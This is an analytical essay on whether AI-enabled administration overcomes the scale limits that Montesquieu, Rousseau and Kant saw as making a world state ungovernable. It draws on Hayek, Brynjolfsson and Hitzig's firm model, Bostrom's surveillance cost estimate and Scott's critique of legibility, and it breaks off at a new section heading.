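# Whether AI administration removes the limits of scale that made a world state ungovernable

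## What Montesquieu and Kant said about the size of states

A world state is a single government with supreme power to make and enforce law over all humankind. Kings, popes, poets and philosophers have proposed one since ancient times, often as a cure for war. Critics have raised two seemingly conflicting fears. One is that such a government would be so strong that nobody could resist or escape it. The other is that it would be too weak to govern, because orders from one centre would lose their effect long before they reached distant regions. This second fear rests on a scale limit, the claim that beyond some size a government can no longer make its laws effective.

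The best-known statement of the argument that a state can be too large to govern is in the First Supplement to Immanuel Kant's *Toward Perpetual Peace* (1795). The German philosopher held that laws lose force as a government's range grows, and that a state covering the whole world would become a despotism and then fall apart. Montesquieu, in *The Spirit of the Laws* (1748), and Jean-Jacques Rousseau, in *The Social Contract* (1762), had discussed the problem earlier. In their day an order generally travelled at the speed of a horse or a ship, and a ruler learned about a distant province mainly from the officials who ran it.

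AI-enabled administration might change those conditions. The term means using AI to observe people and officials, analyse the results, and make or carry out official decisions. If a central government could see and act everywhere at once, the limit on scale might no longer apply, and a global authority that once looked impossible might become workable, as might a global despotism. Which of these to expect depends partly on the structure of the eighteenth-century argument and on how much of it relied on slow communication.

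### Montesquieu on distance and unchecked power

Montesquieu (1689–1755) was a French aristocrat who compared governments in *The Spirit of the Laws*, which the *Federalist Papers* later cited as an authority on republics. Book VIII describes how governments become corrupt, and in chapters 16 to 20 he matches each kind of government to a size. Republics suit small states, monarchies suit medium-sized ones, and large empires end up under despots. A state's spirit changes as it grows or shrinks, so a people that wants to keep its constitution has to keep its borders roughly where they are.

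Montesquieu's reasons differ by kind of government. In a large republic, he argues, some men have large fortunes and are less moderate as a result. Offices carry too much power to entrust safely to anyone, and an ambitious citizen begins to think that he can become great by oppressing the others. The public good gives way to a thousand private interests. In a small republic, people see their common interest more clearly, and abuses spread less widely and find less protection. Small republics risk being conquered, so he proposed that they form confederations. His reasons concern wealth, ambition, and how much citizens can see of their own affairs, and hardly any of them have to do with how fast a message travels.

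Montesquieu argues that distance makes a very large monarchy hard to hold together. The great nobles live on their own estates, out of the prince's sight and with their own courts, and they can stop obeying him because punishment would be slow to reach them. He points to Charlemagne, who had to divide his empire almost as soon as he had founded it, and to the empires of Alexander and Attila, which broke up after their founders died.

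Montesquieu treats despotism as the remedy for this. In chapter 19, he writes that a large empire presupposes a ruler with despotic authority, and he gives four reasons. The ruler must decide quickly to make up for the distance his decisions travel. Fear must keep remote governors and magistrates from becoming negligent. The law must come from a single person. It must also change continually, because unforeseen events multiply with the size of the state. Such a ruler has no time for an assembly that debates or a court that holds him to last year's rule. Unchecked power makes up for poor communication by letting him control through fear the governors he cannot watch.

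Montesquieu's evidence for all this is thin. Besides the fallen empires, he relies on a contrast between Asia, where wide plains favour great empires that only severe rule can hold together, and Europe, where natural barriers produce states of moderate size that can live under law. He ties the contrast to a "servile spirit" among Asian peoples, which is prejudice and explains nothing. China was hard for him to explain, because missionaries described it as a vast, old and admirably run empire. In chapter 21 he partly disputes their reports and partly explains them. He says that famine was frequent in China and that hungry people formed bands that could grow into armies and march on the capital, so a Chinese emperor learned of bad administration faster than European princes did and had better reason to correct it. Even on his own account, then, a very large state could govern tolerably if news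 of abuses reached the centre quickly, although in China that news came as the threat of revolt.

### Rousseau on the cost of officials

Montesquieu argues that a large empire fails because its governors are out of reach. Rousseau adds that governing at a distance is expensive. In book II, chapter 9 of *The Social Contract*, he compares administration to a weight on a lever, which grows heavier as the lever grows longer. The same people pay for the administration of their city, their district and their province, then for the great governorships and viceroyalties, and finally for the supreme administration. Each tier costs more than the one below it. Rousseau thinks that the people get worse government for this money than a single authority would give them, and that the expense leaves almost nothing for emergencies.

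In Rousseau's oversized state, the officials are themselves a problem. The leaders have more business than they can handle and see nothing with their own eyes, so in practice clerks govern the state. Distant officials try to escape the central authority or deceive it, and keeping them in line uses up the energy that should have gone into the happiness of the people. Economists now call this a principal-agent problem, the difficulty of getting someone to carry out your orders when you cannot fully see what they do. Rousseau concluded that such a state collapses under its own weight, even without an enemy.

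Rousseau also lists troubles that have less to do with administration. People feel little affection for rulers they never see, or for fellow citizens who are mostly strangers. One code of law cannot suit provinces with different customs and climates, yet several codes under one ruler confuse people who move and marry across the boundaries. He gives one reason for a state to grow, which is that it must be strong enough to withstand its neighbours, but he ranks this below the reasons for staying small because it is merely external. A world state would have no neighbours, so by his reasoning it would have all the disadvantages of size without the one advantage.

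### Kant's three passages

Kant wrote about the size of states several times, and three passages matter most here. Scholars cite him by volume and page of the Prussian Academy edition, so 8:367 means page 367 of volume 8.

The earliest of the three is in the essay *On the Common Saying* (1793), at 8:310–311. Bo Fang (2024) bases much of his interpretation on it in *Kant on the Despotic Danger of a World State*. Kant reasons that constant war should drive states into a common constitution, just as violence drives individuals to accept public law. But if such a peace would endanger freedom even more than war does, by leading to "the most fearful despotism", he thinks states should instead form a federation without a single head, under an agreed law of nations. He adds in a parenthesis that states that grew too large have ended in such despotism more than once. He does not name these states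 or mention weak enforcement.

Kant does mention weak enforcement in *Toward Perpetual Peace* (1795, 8:367). He considers a world of separate states a condition of war unless a federation prevents the fighting, but he prefers it to one power outgrowing the others and becoming a universal monarchy. He explains why in half a sentence, saying that laws lose vigour as the range of government expands, and that a soulless despotism, after destroying the seed of good, finally declines into anarchy. He places the peace of despotism in "the burial ground of freedom". He adds that every ruler would like to secure peace by ruling the whole world, but that nature prevents this by keeping peoples apart through language and religion.

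The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *World Government* (2006) explains that Kant opposed "universal monarchy" because a monarchy, unlike a republic, does not guarantee the freedom and equality of individuals. On that reading, his objection would not apply to a world republic. Fang relies on Franz Bosbach's history of the term, in which it meant a supreme power entitled to intervene in the affairs of every state in Europe, whether or not a king held that power. This meaning fits Kant's vocabulary better, since he thought that a king could govern in a republican manner and that an assembly could be despotic.

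The third passage comes from the *Metaphysics of Morals* (1797), at 6:350. Kant says there that rights between states become definitive only in a universal union of states, like the union by which a people becomes a state. Pauline Kleingeld quotes this in *Approaching Perpetual Peace* (2004) as evidence that a world federation remained his ideal. But on the same page Kant says that if such a union covered too much territory, nobody could govern it or protect its members. This objection concerns governability, not despotism, and it applies to a lawful union as much as to an empire won by war.

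Earlier in *Toward Perpetual Peace* (8:352), Kant defines a government as republican when the power that executes the laws is separate from the power that makes them. It is despotic when the ruler carries out laws he has made himself and so treats the public will as his private will. The definition does not depend on cruelty or the number of rulers, and Kant holds that a democracy in which the whole people both legislates and governs is necessarily despotic. Fang finds a further standard in Kant's other remarks, by which a state whose laws are public and fixed in form is still despotic in substance if they serve a private interest, because its citizens could not all rationally agree to them.

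### Four claims in one sentence

The half-sentence at 8:367 contains four claims:

- Enforcement weakens as the range of government grows.
- Rule over a very large range turns despotic.
- Despotism destroys "the seed of good".
- Despotism ends in anarchy.

One older English translation may give readers the impression that Kant's claims form a single chain of reasoning, because it says that laws lose vigour and "hence" a soulless despotism falls into anarchy. The Cambridge translation has "and", as does the German (*und*). Kant lists the claims without saying which of them support the others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy similarly treats his arguments from tyranny and from remoteness as separate, and notes that he combines the fear of an all-powerful world government with the fear of a powerless one.

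If some technology gave laws their full force at any distance, the claim about enforcement would be false. Whether the claim about despotism would also be false depends on why large states become despotic. If Montesquieu is right, the ruler of a great empire governs by fear because he has no better way to control people he cannot see, and a ruler who could see them might be able to govern through assemblies, courts and settled law. This is the most hopeful inference the texts allow, but the technology would remove one need for despotism and leave other causes in place. Kant does not mention distance in his own reasons for expecting rulers to abuse power. In *Idea for a Universal History* (1784), he writes that human beings need a master to restrain them, and that the master is another human being who needs one too. In *Toward Perpetual Peace*, he says that possessing power unavoidably corrupts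 the free judgement of reason. Both remarks apply to a ruler with perfect communications. Kant also defines despotism by who makes the law, which a technology for carrying it out more faithfully would not change.

Kant does not explain what he means by the "seed of good" at 8:367. Fang links it to the public's habit of judging and criticising its rulers, and he connects the passage to *On the Common Saying*, where Kant calls paternal government the greatest despotism thinkable. A paternal ruler treats his subjects as children who must wait for him to decide how they should be happy. This harm comes from a despotism that functions well, and stronger enforcement would not reduce it.

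In his *Anthropology* (1798), Kant classifies political conditions by whether they have law, freedom and force. A republic has all three, despotism has law and force without freedom, and anarchy has law and freedom without force. The scheme is later than *Toward Perpetual Peace*, and his terms had shifted somewhat in between, but it shows that a despotism must lose force before it becomes anarchy. The only cause of lost force that Kant mentions at 8:367 is the range of government, so his claim that a world despotism would fall into anarchy seems to depend on his claim that laws weaken as government expands. The dependence may not be total, since a despotism could also break up through a revolt or a quarrel among its commanders. Still, the one consolation in Kant's sentence was that a world despotism would not last, because law is weak at a distance. A technology that made distant law easier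 to enforce and changed nothing else would remove that consolation.

### What AI-enabled administration would have to do

The three functions in the definition of AI-enabled administration match three complaints in Montesquieu and Rousseau.

Observing means collecting information about people, and about officials as they work, from sources such as cameras, payment records and case files. It addresses the complaints that the prince cannot watch distant nobles and that leaders see nothing for themselves. Analysing means sorting that information, finding patterns in it and picking out what needs attention. It addresses Rousseau's complaint that the centre has more business than it can handle. Deciding means making official decisions, such as refusing a permit, and carrying them out, for example by stopping a payment. It addresses the problem that punishment is slow to reach distant places, and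 it could make some of Rousseau's tiers of clerks unnecessary.

A government may have one of these functions without the others. Cameras do little for a ministry that has nobody to study the recordings, and a system that flags an offence changes nothing if the local police ignore it. To refute the claim about enforcement across the whole world, all three functions would have to work together, far from the capital as well as in it.

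Automated decision-making also bears on despotism in Kant's strict sense, in which the executive makes the laws it enforces. Montesquieu's despot needs a law that comes from one person and changes with events. A central office that could rewrite an automated system's rules overnight, and have every local case follow them by morning, would have that kind of power. The same system could also hold officials to published rules made by a separate legislature.

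### What Kant was objecting to

All this assumes that Kant objected to the size of a world state. Several of his interpreters think he objected to something else, and if some of them are right, technology is irrelevant to his argument.

According to Kleingeld, Kant objects to forcing states into a world state. He lets individuals without a state compel one another to enter one, because they have no public law to lose and even a bad state counts as progress. States already have law inside their borders. If they had a right to compel one another, the strongest would set the terms and might destroy republican institutions in the states it absorbed. Kleingeld thinks the more basic reason is autonomy, meaning that a people that gives itself laws, or could come to do so, must decide for itself whether to join. An argument from risk alone would permit just states to absorb unjust ones for the good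 of the people there, which Kant does not permit. She says Kant is not arguing that a federal world state is likelier to be despotic than its members. On her account, he recommended a voluntary league as the way to start and kept a federation with coercive powers as the goal. AI-enabled administration does not affect this objection, because a world authority founded by conquest would be wrong however well it was run. The objection would not apply to one that states joined freely, even if it ran badly.

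Arthur Ripstein's reading, as Fang reports it, is similar. He takes the warning about soulless despotism to express Kant's rejection of colonialism. On that reading, better tools for governing would not answer Kant's objection, because he denies that the colonizer has a right to rule.

Fang replies that whether a state is despotic depends on how it governs now and has no necessary connection with how it began. Kant himself conceded that civil society usually began in violence. The reply has merit, but it does not refute Kleingeld's case. Her account explains the pages on coercion well (8:355–357), and the passage at 8:367 does describe one power overgrowing the rest. But Kant objects there on the ground that laws weaken as government expands. In 1793 he had blamed states that were "too large", and in 1797 he applied the limit on size to a union of states that he regarded as the goal of international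 law. So even if Kleingeld is right that Kant objected to force, he also objected to size.

B. Sharon Byrd and Joachim Hruschka suggest a third target for Kant's objection. They argue that a single world state tends to eliminate cultural diversity, and that it is despotic because it takes no account of its many peoples, their differences and their potential for dispute. Fang objects that Kant means "people" in the political sense and never supposed that a state must be culturally uniform. If Byrd and Hruschka are right, technology affects part of the objection. Automated administration might apply different rules in different places at little extra cost, which would ease Rousseau's worry about uniform laws, or it might impose one pattern everywhere more thoroughly than clerks could.

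Ingeborg Maus does think size is the issue. She argues that Kant's views on how large a state should be depend entirely on how much territory is compatible with democracy. Fang also doubts this, because Kant did not regard democracy as the cure for despotism and thought monarchies were easier to reform. On Maus's reading, technology is clearly relevant, but it would have to help citizens deliberate and legislate across great distances. AI-enabled administration, as defined by its three functions, instead serves the people who govern.

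AI administration bears most directly on the plainest reading of Kant's objection, that a world state would be too large to govern. Jürgen Habermas and Thomas Pogge, whom Fang cites among Kant's critics, attribute that argument to Kant's limited historical experience. Fang agrees that technology can solve the problem of effective governance, but he argues that Kant's real reason for rejecting a world state was the difficulty of keeping the public alert enough to restrain such a remote power.

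## The case that AI makes a world authority workable

Kant's claim that distance weakens law is empirical, and conditions have changed since 1795. Habermas and Pogge attribute the claim to his limited historical experience, and Fang reports that the same criticism applies to his belief that differences of language and religion would keep peoples from merging. Messages now cross the world in moments, and India and China each have about 1.4 billion people, more than the roughly one billion in the whole world during Kant's lifetime.

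If Kant's objection to a world state is out of date, one obstacle is gone, but that alone is not a reason to create such a state. Habermas's position illustrates the difference. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes him as treating Kant's voluntary league as a stage on the way to a world republic. Yet Mathias Koenig-Archibugi, who thinks a world government is more plausible and more desirable than its critics allow, lists Habermas among the cosmopolitan thinkers who consider a world state a step too far.

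### Weapons and the scale of states

Some political scientists go further and argue that technology determines how large a state can become. Alexander Wendt (2003), in *Why a World State is Inevitable*, predicts a global monopoly on the legitimate use of organised violence, and guesses that it will take 100 to 200 years. He thinks Kant rejected a world state partly because the technology of the time made one impossible. Wendt believes that technical change has since made war more damaging and allowed people to organise states on a larger scale, a point he credits to the political scientist Daniel Deudney.

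Deudney argues that how large a state must be to protect its people depends on how far and how hard its enemies can strike. Gunpowder and artillery helped European states expand at the expense of weaker ones. Nuclear-armed ballistic missiles can cross any frontier and destroy a state in a single attack, so even the largest states can no longer guarantee their people's safety alone. Wendt adds that states keep developing such weapons because each fears falling behind, and that this rivalry therefore pushes towards larger political units.

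Wendt attributes three doubts about a world state to Kant: that nobody could enforce political authority across the globe, that states will not give up their sovereignty, and that a world state would be despotic. He thinks technology removes the first doubt, because a government can now project force anywhere on the planet. He addresses the other two with an argument based on the human desire for recognition rather than on technology.

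Long-range force addresses Montesquieu's worry that punishment is slow to reach a disobedient noble, but it does much less to solve Rousseau's problem of ill-informed leaders. A government with missiles may still not know whether a distant province assesses its taxes fairly or whether its clinics have medicine. Wendt himself holds that keeping order by coercion takes more resources and is less stable than keeping it by consent, and that a world empire that denied its subjects recognition would eventually break up. Deudney has since dismissed a hierarchical world state as impractical, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia, and prefers a federal order of mutual restraint.

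Wendt later told Science 2.0 that he would now emphasize the internet more than he did in 2003. That shifts the argument from force to information, where AI matters most.

### Hayek on what a centre cannot know

The most serious objection to running a large society from one centre comes from economics. Ludwig von Mises argued that without private ownership of the means of production, capital goods would have no genuine market prices, so a planner could not allocate them efficiently. In the 1930s Oskar Lange and Abba Lerner replied that a planning board with enough information could efficiently set prices and production targets for a whole economy. Friedrich Hayek responded in 1945, in *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, that the board could never have that information.

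*AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, by the economists Erik Brynjolfsson and Zoë Hitzig (2025), starts from this reply. Hayek argued that much of what matters for a good decision is "knowledge of the particular circumstances of time and place", such as which freight journeys run half empty or what spare stock could fill a gap when supplies fail. Such knowledge is scattered among countless people and goes out of date quickly. Some of it is tacit, meaning that people have it from practice and have not put it into a form they could pass on. A theorist who supposes that the planner already holds all this "assumes the problem away", in Hayek's phrase. He concluded that the person on the spot should make the decision, and added that no single mind could take in all this knowledge even if it arrived.

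This is a harder problem for a world state than slow mail. A faster cable speeds up officials' messages, but it does not help with what officials cannot put into a message. If Hayek is right, a world government with instant communications would still govern badly.

### Making local knowledge transferable

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig think powerful AI could undo both halves of Hayek's argument. They define powerful AI as systems that can do all the cognitive work people can. They base their model on the property rights theory of the firm, which deals with who should own a productive asset when no contract can cover everything that might happen.

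They imagine a headquarters dealing with local managers, such as cafe managers in a chain. Each party can put in effort that no contract could specify, for instance by learning what a neighbourhood likes to eat. The parties then bargain over the proceeds, and each receives its Shapley value, a share based on how much it adds, on average, to the groups it could join. A manager who owns her cafe can keep running it if the bargaining fails, so she has more to gain from learning her customers' tastes. If headquarters owns every cafe, she loses that fallback, but headquarters can coordinate the cafes, which may make everyone's effort more productive.

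Which arrangement is better depends on whether the manager's knowledge can be passed on to headquarters. Suppose it cannot, as Hayek thought. Then even if headquarters owns the ovens, they are useless to it without her. Owning a second cafe's ovens gives it no more bargaining power with her, because those ovens are useless without the second manager. Central ownership therefore weakens the managers' incentives without strengthening headquarters' own. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig prove that local ownership always yields more under these assumptions, which gives Hayek's conclusion a mathematical form.

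If AI turns her knowledge into something headquarters can store and copy, headquarters can hold that knowledge along with the ovens and collect the gains from coordination. Central ownership may then be the better arrangement.

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig describe several ways AI can make local knowledge available to central decision-makers. Software makes old paper records searchable. Models learn know-how from data on skilled people at work, such as transcripts of their conversations or recordings of their eye movements, even when those people could not explain what they do. Some systems, such as those used in fraud detection, find patterns that no person knew. Walmart's analysts in Bentonville, Arkansas, can now use detailed sales data to find out which customers are loyal to peppermint ice cream, something a shopkeeper used to know better than any distant executive.

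Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's business examples show central control working, though mostly with older technology. In the 1980s the headquarters of Mrs. Fields Cookies used an expert system to tell each shop when to mix dough, which varieties to promote and when to hand out free samples. Walmart linked its stores to headquarters by satellite from 1987, and central managers decided what each store would stock. They also cite the growing dominance of large firms. The four biggest American retailers had less than 15 per cent of the market in the 1970s and have over 40 per cent today.

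These cases are weak evidence about AI. Most of the change came before modern AI, and a few firms can dominate an industry while leaving their local managers free to decide. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig themselves leave it to further research to test whether firms that adopt AI centralise their decisions. Retailing is also an easy case for central control, since every sale is recorded and a tin of soup is the same in every town. Much of what a government needs to know, such as whether a village trusts its magistrate, is not recorded in this way.

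### Processing capacity and Proposition 3

Transferring knowledge to a headquarters does not help if its staff cannot read it all. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig cite an estimate that conscious human reasoning handles as little as 60 bits of information per second, and every transfer between people adds delay and misunderstanding. They use the term "processing capacity" for the amount of information a centre can take in and coordinate. AI had already raised this capacity by 2025, when models could read hundreds or even a couple of thousand pages at once and find relevant facts in very large datasets.

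Proposition 3 of their paper describes how much this matters. Central ownership yields more than local ownership if

λ > (N/K) × (1 + α(N + 1)/(N − 1))

where

- N is the number of local managers, each with one bundle of assets and knowledge.
- K is the number of those bundles that headquarters can process at once, and cannot exceed N.
- λ (lambda) is the coordination multiplier, the factor by which extra effort becomes more productive when headquarters directs a manager's assets together with others. It is at least 1.
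- α (alpha) measures local autonomy. It is the share of the value of extra effort that a manager could realise alone, compared with working alongside headquarters, and runs from 0 to 1.

The formula is the sum of the managers' incentives. Let V be the value of a little extra effort when one manager works with headquarters and only that manager's assets are involved. In the bargaining, this kind of partnership has a weight of (N − 1)/(2(N + 1)), and what the manager could earn alone has a weight of one half. With N = 200, the partnership weight is 199/402, or about 0.495. If α is 0.3, a manager who owns her assets has an incentive of 0.495V from the partnership and 0.5 × 0.3V = 0.15V from what she could earn alone. That makes 0.645V per manager, or about 129V across all 200.

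Central ownership removes the fallback. It also makes the partnership worth λ times as much, but only for the bundles that headquarters can process. If K is 20, the total is 20 × 0.495 × λV, or 9.9λV. Central ownership wins if 9.9λ exceeds 129, which requires λ to be above 13.0. Coordination would have to make local effort thirteen times as productive, which is hard to believe of any organisation. If K rises to 100, the threshold falls to 2.6. If headquarters can process all 200 bundles, the threshold is 1.3, so a gain of about 30 per cent from coordination is enough.

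The thresholds also depend on how well the managers can do by themselves:

| Bundles headquarters can process (K), out of N = 200 | Threshold for λ if α = 0 | If α = 0.3 | If α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 10.0 | 13.0 | 20.1 |
| 100 | 2.0 | 2.6 | 4.0 |
| 200 | 1.0 | 1.3 | 2.0 |

In the model, central ownership is certain to be better above the threshold, but it may still be better below it, for example if headquarters' own effort is especially valuable. A λ of 5 with K at 20 therefore does not prove that local ownership is better. More processing capacity increases the range of cases in which central ownership is certain to be better within the model.

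The numbers depend on several simplifications. All managers are equally productive, and λ is the same however many bundles headquarters combines, which Brynjolfsson and Hitzig admit is a strong assumption. They also compare only two arrangements, in which headquarters owns either everything or nothing. A sensible firm whose headquarters could process only 20 of 200 bundles would leave the other 180 to their managers. In the model, headquarters must own all 200 or none, and if it owns them all, its partnerships with those 180 managers are worth nothing. This is why the threshold is so high when K is small.

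The formula usefully restates the limit on scale. If K stays at 20 while N grows from 200 to 2,000, the threshold rises from 13 to 130, much as Kant would have expected. The threshold rises because N grows relative to K. If a centre can process every unit however many there are, the threshold settles near 1 + α as N grows, and for α = 0.3 it is higher with two managers (1.9) than with 200 (1.3). In this model, size stops being an obstacle once processing capacity keeps up with it. I know of no clearer formal ground for thinking that a world authority could be workable.

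### From firms to governments

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig write about firms and, more loosely, whole economies. In a version of their model for governments, headquarters becomes a world authority and the managers become national or local governments. Their assets are the powers and agencies they control, and their effort goes into work such as training inspectors or learning which districts flood. The coordination multiplier is what these governments gain when one authority directs them together. N = 200 happens to be close to the number of states in the world, but a real authority would have to deal with far more units, down to single towns and offices.

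Nobody has measured λ for governments, and it surely varies by subject. It may be high for epidemics, since one country's failure to report an outbreak can undo other countries' precautions. It is probably low for street lighting. So even on favourable assumptions about AI, the model supports central control only where local decisions depend heavily on each other.

The analogy also has limits. In the model, the parties agree at the start on who will own what, so at best it describes a union that states have joined freely. It also assumes that ownership, once agreed, is secure. Courts and police outside the firm normally enforce ownership, but a world state would have no higher court to make it keep the agreement. And the model ranks arrangements by the total value they produce. Firms can express that value in money, while a government has to weigh order against liberty, and its citizens disagree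 about how much of one to give up for the other. The model also does not address Kant's question of who makes the law.

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig write that the political danger depends less on centralisation itself than on whether those who hold power are accountable. They also warn that people with fewer decisions to make may have less reason to educate themselves, which could weaken civic life. That would matter to Fang, who thinks Kant relies mainly on an alert public to protect against despotism.

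### What the authors hold back

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig discuss several limits on their own argument. The most important for government is that systems that learn from past data do well on common situations but can fail on unusual ones, of which there are a great many. As of 2025, they thought that people still learned better from a few examples and were better at reading faces and voices. They expect AI to catch up, and they note that betting on lasting human superiority means rejecting the premise of transformative AI. But a government has to deal with rare cases even if they are a small share of the total. If a tax office misjudges an unusual taxpayer, it may ruin him, which is far more serious than a retailer losing a sale because it misjudged a customer.

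Incomplete contracts are another limit, and better AI would not remove it. No designer can specify in advance what a system should do in every situation, and machines that act on each other create new situations. Local AI systems might therefore need the authority to act when something unforeseen happens. If so, a government run entirely by machines could still be decentralised, with provincial software exercising the discretion that provincial governors once had. The centre could then not be sure that the software would act as the centre intended. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig answer that in the studies they had seen by 2025, a single capable AI agent often did as well as a group. That may favour central control, but it does not make contracts complete.

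Brynjolfsson and Hitzig also discuss delay, since no signal travels faster than light. A signal can take more than 20 minutes to reach Mars, and the reply takes as long again, so a rover has to act by itself. On Earth, light could travel halfway round the globe in about a fifteenth of a second, a delay that matters to a trading algorithm or a drone in combat but not to someone deciding a pension claim. A world state confined to one planet would face almost none of the delay that troubled Montesquieu. But they add that local decisions may have an advantage in turbulent times, when quick reactions to local information matter most.

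Law can also keep decisions local. Some countries require data to stay within their borders, and many rules require a human to make or review a decision. These rules could slow the creation of a global authority, but one that already had supreme power could repeal them. People may also want a human judge to pass sentence, and that preference might outlast the rules if the authority had to take notice of it.

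AI could also move knowledge from headquarters to local offices by making expertise easy to copy. A small country could then draw on the best legal or medical advice without joining a world authority. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig accept this, but they think the centre keeps its advantage where local decisions are closely linked, and overall they expect the exceptions to cover a shrinking share of the economy. Their argument is strong as a conditional claim about very capable AI but much weaker as a forecast, because it depends on how quickly AI comes to handle unusual cases and on gains from coordination that nobody has measured.

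### The cost of watching everyone

Even a well-informed world authority would have to enforce its rules. International bodies mostly deal with states, and a state that defies them can be hard to punish short of war. In *AI will create a World Government*, Ira Straus (2025), an advocate of federal world government, points out that modern governments keep order by restraining individual offenders. He thinks AI surveillance could allow a global authority to do the same. If it could identify the few dangerous people, it might leave everyone else alone, and he imagines a freer world government than any past thinker proposed. He admits that the same tools could produce a more extreme totalitarianism than ever before. Straus offers no evidence about which outcome is more likely, and much of his essay concerns an AI that sets up its own government, but his distinction between punishing states and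 punishing people is sound.

Enforcing law on individuals everywhere would require a way to observe them. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2019) describes one in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*. He worries that a future invention might let a small group destroy a city with easily available materials. Every state would then need to stop such people before they acted, because a single state that refused would endanger the others. Bostrom concludes that the world might need both very effective policing within states and strong government above them.

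His illustration is a "High-tech Panopticon", named after Jeremy Bentham's design for a prison in which a guard could see into every cell. Everyone wears a tag around the neck with cameras and microphones. AI interprets the recordings in real time and passes anything suspicious to a human officer, who can question the wearer or send a drone or a police unit. Other people and AI systems monitor the officers to prevent abuse. The scheme covers all three functions of AI-enabled administration, but people still make the important decisions and police still have to attend in person.

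Bostrom suggests that if the cost of monitoring fell to around $140 per person per year, the authorities could monitor the whole world for less than 1 per cent of world GDP. For the 2019 population of about 7.7 billion, the total would be $1.08 trillion. That was about 1.2 per cent of world GDP at market exchange rates (about $88 trillion) and about 0.8 per cent after adjustment for lower prices in poorer countries (above $130 trillion), so Bostrom's figure held only on the adjusted measure. The population in 2026 is about 8.3 billion, which raises the cost to $1.16 trillion, but GDP has grown as well, and the share is now close to 1 per cent even at market rates.

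The arithmetic works, but the $140 is an assumed future price. It comes to 38 cents a day, or 1.6 cents per hour of recording, and has to cover the tag, transmission, storage, AI analysis and the wages of the people who check alerts and investigate them. Even a video stream of one megabit per second produces about 4 terabytes per person in a year, so the cost of storage would depend heavily on how long the authority kept its recordings. If the true cost were ten times higher, the bill would have been about 12 per cent of world GDP in 2019 at market rates. Bostrom expects costs to fall because cameras, storage and computing keep getting cheaper, and he thinks savings on crime, courts and prisons could cover the expense. Wages are less likely to fall in the same way.

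The average also doesn't show who would pay. In a country with a yearly income of $700 a head, $140 is a fifth of that income, so a world authority would have to tax rich regions to watch poor ones. Still, a cost anywhere near Bostrom's figure would seriously weaken Rousseau's claim that governing at a distance must exhaust the people who pay for it.

Bostrom does not recommend the scheme or judge whether its benefits outweigh its dangers, which include a captured world government that nobody could replace. He also says that a global institution may be more prone than a national one to "bureaucratic sclerosis" and to drifting away from the public interest, because it is further from the people. Rousseau made much the same complaint about distant officials, but Bostrom applies it even to a world under camera surveillance.

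## The case that the limit on size survives AI

Bostrom's worry about distant institutions suggests that slow communication was only part of what made large states hard to govern. Several arguments about central control support this. Most of them began as criticism of planned economies or particular autocracies, so it matters whether more capable AI would solve the problems they describe and whether those problems grow with the size of the state.

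### Knowledge that comes from choosing

Hayek's 1945 argument assumes that somebody already has the knowledge a planner lacks. In a 1968 lecture, *Competition as a Discovery Procedure*, he described competition as a way of finding out facts that nobody would otherwise know. Until a baker opens a shop in a new district, neither she nor the residents can say how much of her bread they will want. The American economist James Buchanan took the idea further in a short 1982 essay, *Order Defined in the Process of Its Emergence*. He argued that people form their preferences by choosing, rather than starting with a complete list, so even an all-knowing planner could not work out in advance what a market would produce.

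If Buchanan is right, a centre that chooses on people's behalf stops them from creating the information it wanted to collect. An essay from the Cosmos Institute argues similarly that planning an economy with AI would destroy the system the planner had to model, because an economy depends on its members' interpretations and expectations, which shift when a planner observes them and intervenes.

AI that predicts preferences offers a rough test of this. For *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (2024), Joon Sung Park and colleagues interviewed 1,052 Americans for two hours each, gave the transcripts to a language model, and had it answer survey questions as each person would. The model matched people's answers about 85 per cent as well as the people matched their own answers two weeks later. This counts against Buchanan on familiar questions, where much of what people think is evidently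 stable enough to predict. But the people interviewed had already made many decisions about jobs, homes and friends. People who had never chosen a job would have less to tell an interviewer, so the model would have less information to base its predictions on.

More capable AI therefore weakens the argument as it applies to familiar choices. For new ones, a good enough model of a person might predict both what he wants now and what he would come to want. Buchanan would have to reply that only actually choosing settles what the person wants, and nobody has shown that he is right. A centre could also let one province choose freely and copy the results elsewhere, although that province would then be outside the plan. Some readers of the Cosmos Institute essay accepted that nobody could plan everything but thought AI still left room for far more central control than exists today. That seems fair,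 and a world state would need much less than a complete plan.

A planned economy that covered the whole world would have no neighbours to borrow knowledge from. The Soviet bloc did borrow such knowledge, basing prices in its internal trade on those of the world market.

### Simplifying a country and then acting on the simplification

The political scientist James C. Scott argued in *Seeing Like a State* (1998) that governments try to make a society "legible", meaning that they arrange people and land in forms an official can read. Permanent surnames, land registers and standard weights serve this purpose. Every such record must leave out most of the local detail, because an official can use only a few facts at a time. The harm comes when officials rebuild the place to match the record.

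Scott's model case is forestry in eighteenth-century Prussia and Saxony. Officials wanted to know how much timber a forest would yield, so they counted usable wood and ignored the rest. Foresters then cleared mixed woodland and planted rows of a single species, often Norway spruce, which were easy to count and cut. The first crop grew well on soil the old forest had built up. Later crops did worse, and Scott cites an estimate that yields fell by 20 to 30 per cent. The officials had not counted the undergrowth, dead wood and fungi, which had kept the soil fertile.

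Scott thinks the worst disasters required not only simplification but also great confidence in scientific planning, a state willing to use force, and a society too weak to resist. Tanzania had much of this combination between 1973 and 1976, when its government moved about five million people into planned villages whose sites often suited administrators better than farmers.

More capable AI removes one of the reasons for simplifying. A clerk could not keep a record of each tree or apply separate land rules to each village, but a computer system can. But someone still has to decide what to record and what counts as a good forest. A record of every trunk would not have saved the soil if nobody had thought to measure the soil too.

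People may not recognise that they know something important. *The Ethical Knowledge Gap* (Gogoll, 2026) describes a developer who knows that a system keeps data for 72 hours after a user deletes it, but thinks of this as a technical detail and never reports it as a privacy problem. Gogoll adds that ethically relevant knowledge has no equivalent of the price system to gather it. He is writing about software firms, but governments face the same difficulty. An AI system that reads everything might notice such things unprompted, which would weaken this part of the argument as well.

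Scott's warning about acting on the record is harder to answer, because AI that helps officials see more detail also makes it easier for them to reorganise what they see. The problem grows with size, since a larger territory contains more kinds of soil, custom and livelihood, and a single scheme suits a smaller share of them. When one state plants the wrong trees, foresters in the next can compare results and learn from the mistake, but a world state that applied one scheme everywhere would lose that comparison.

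### People who know they are being watched

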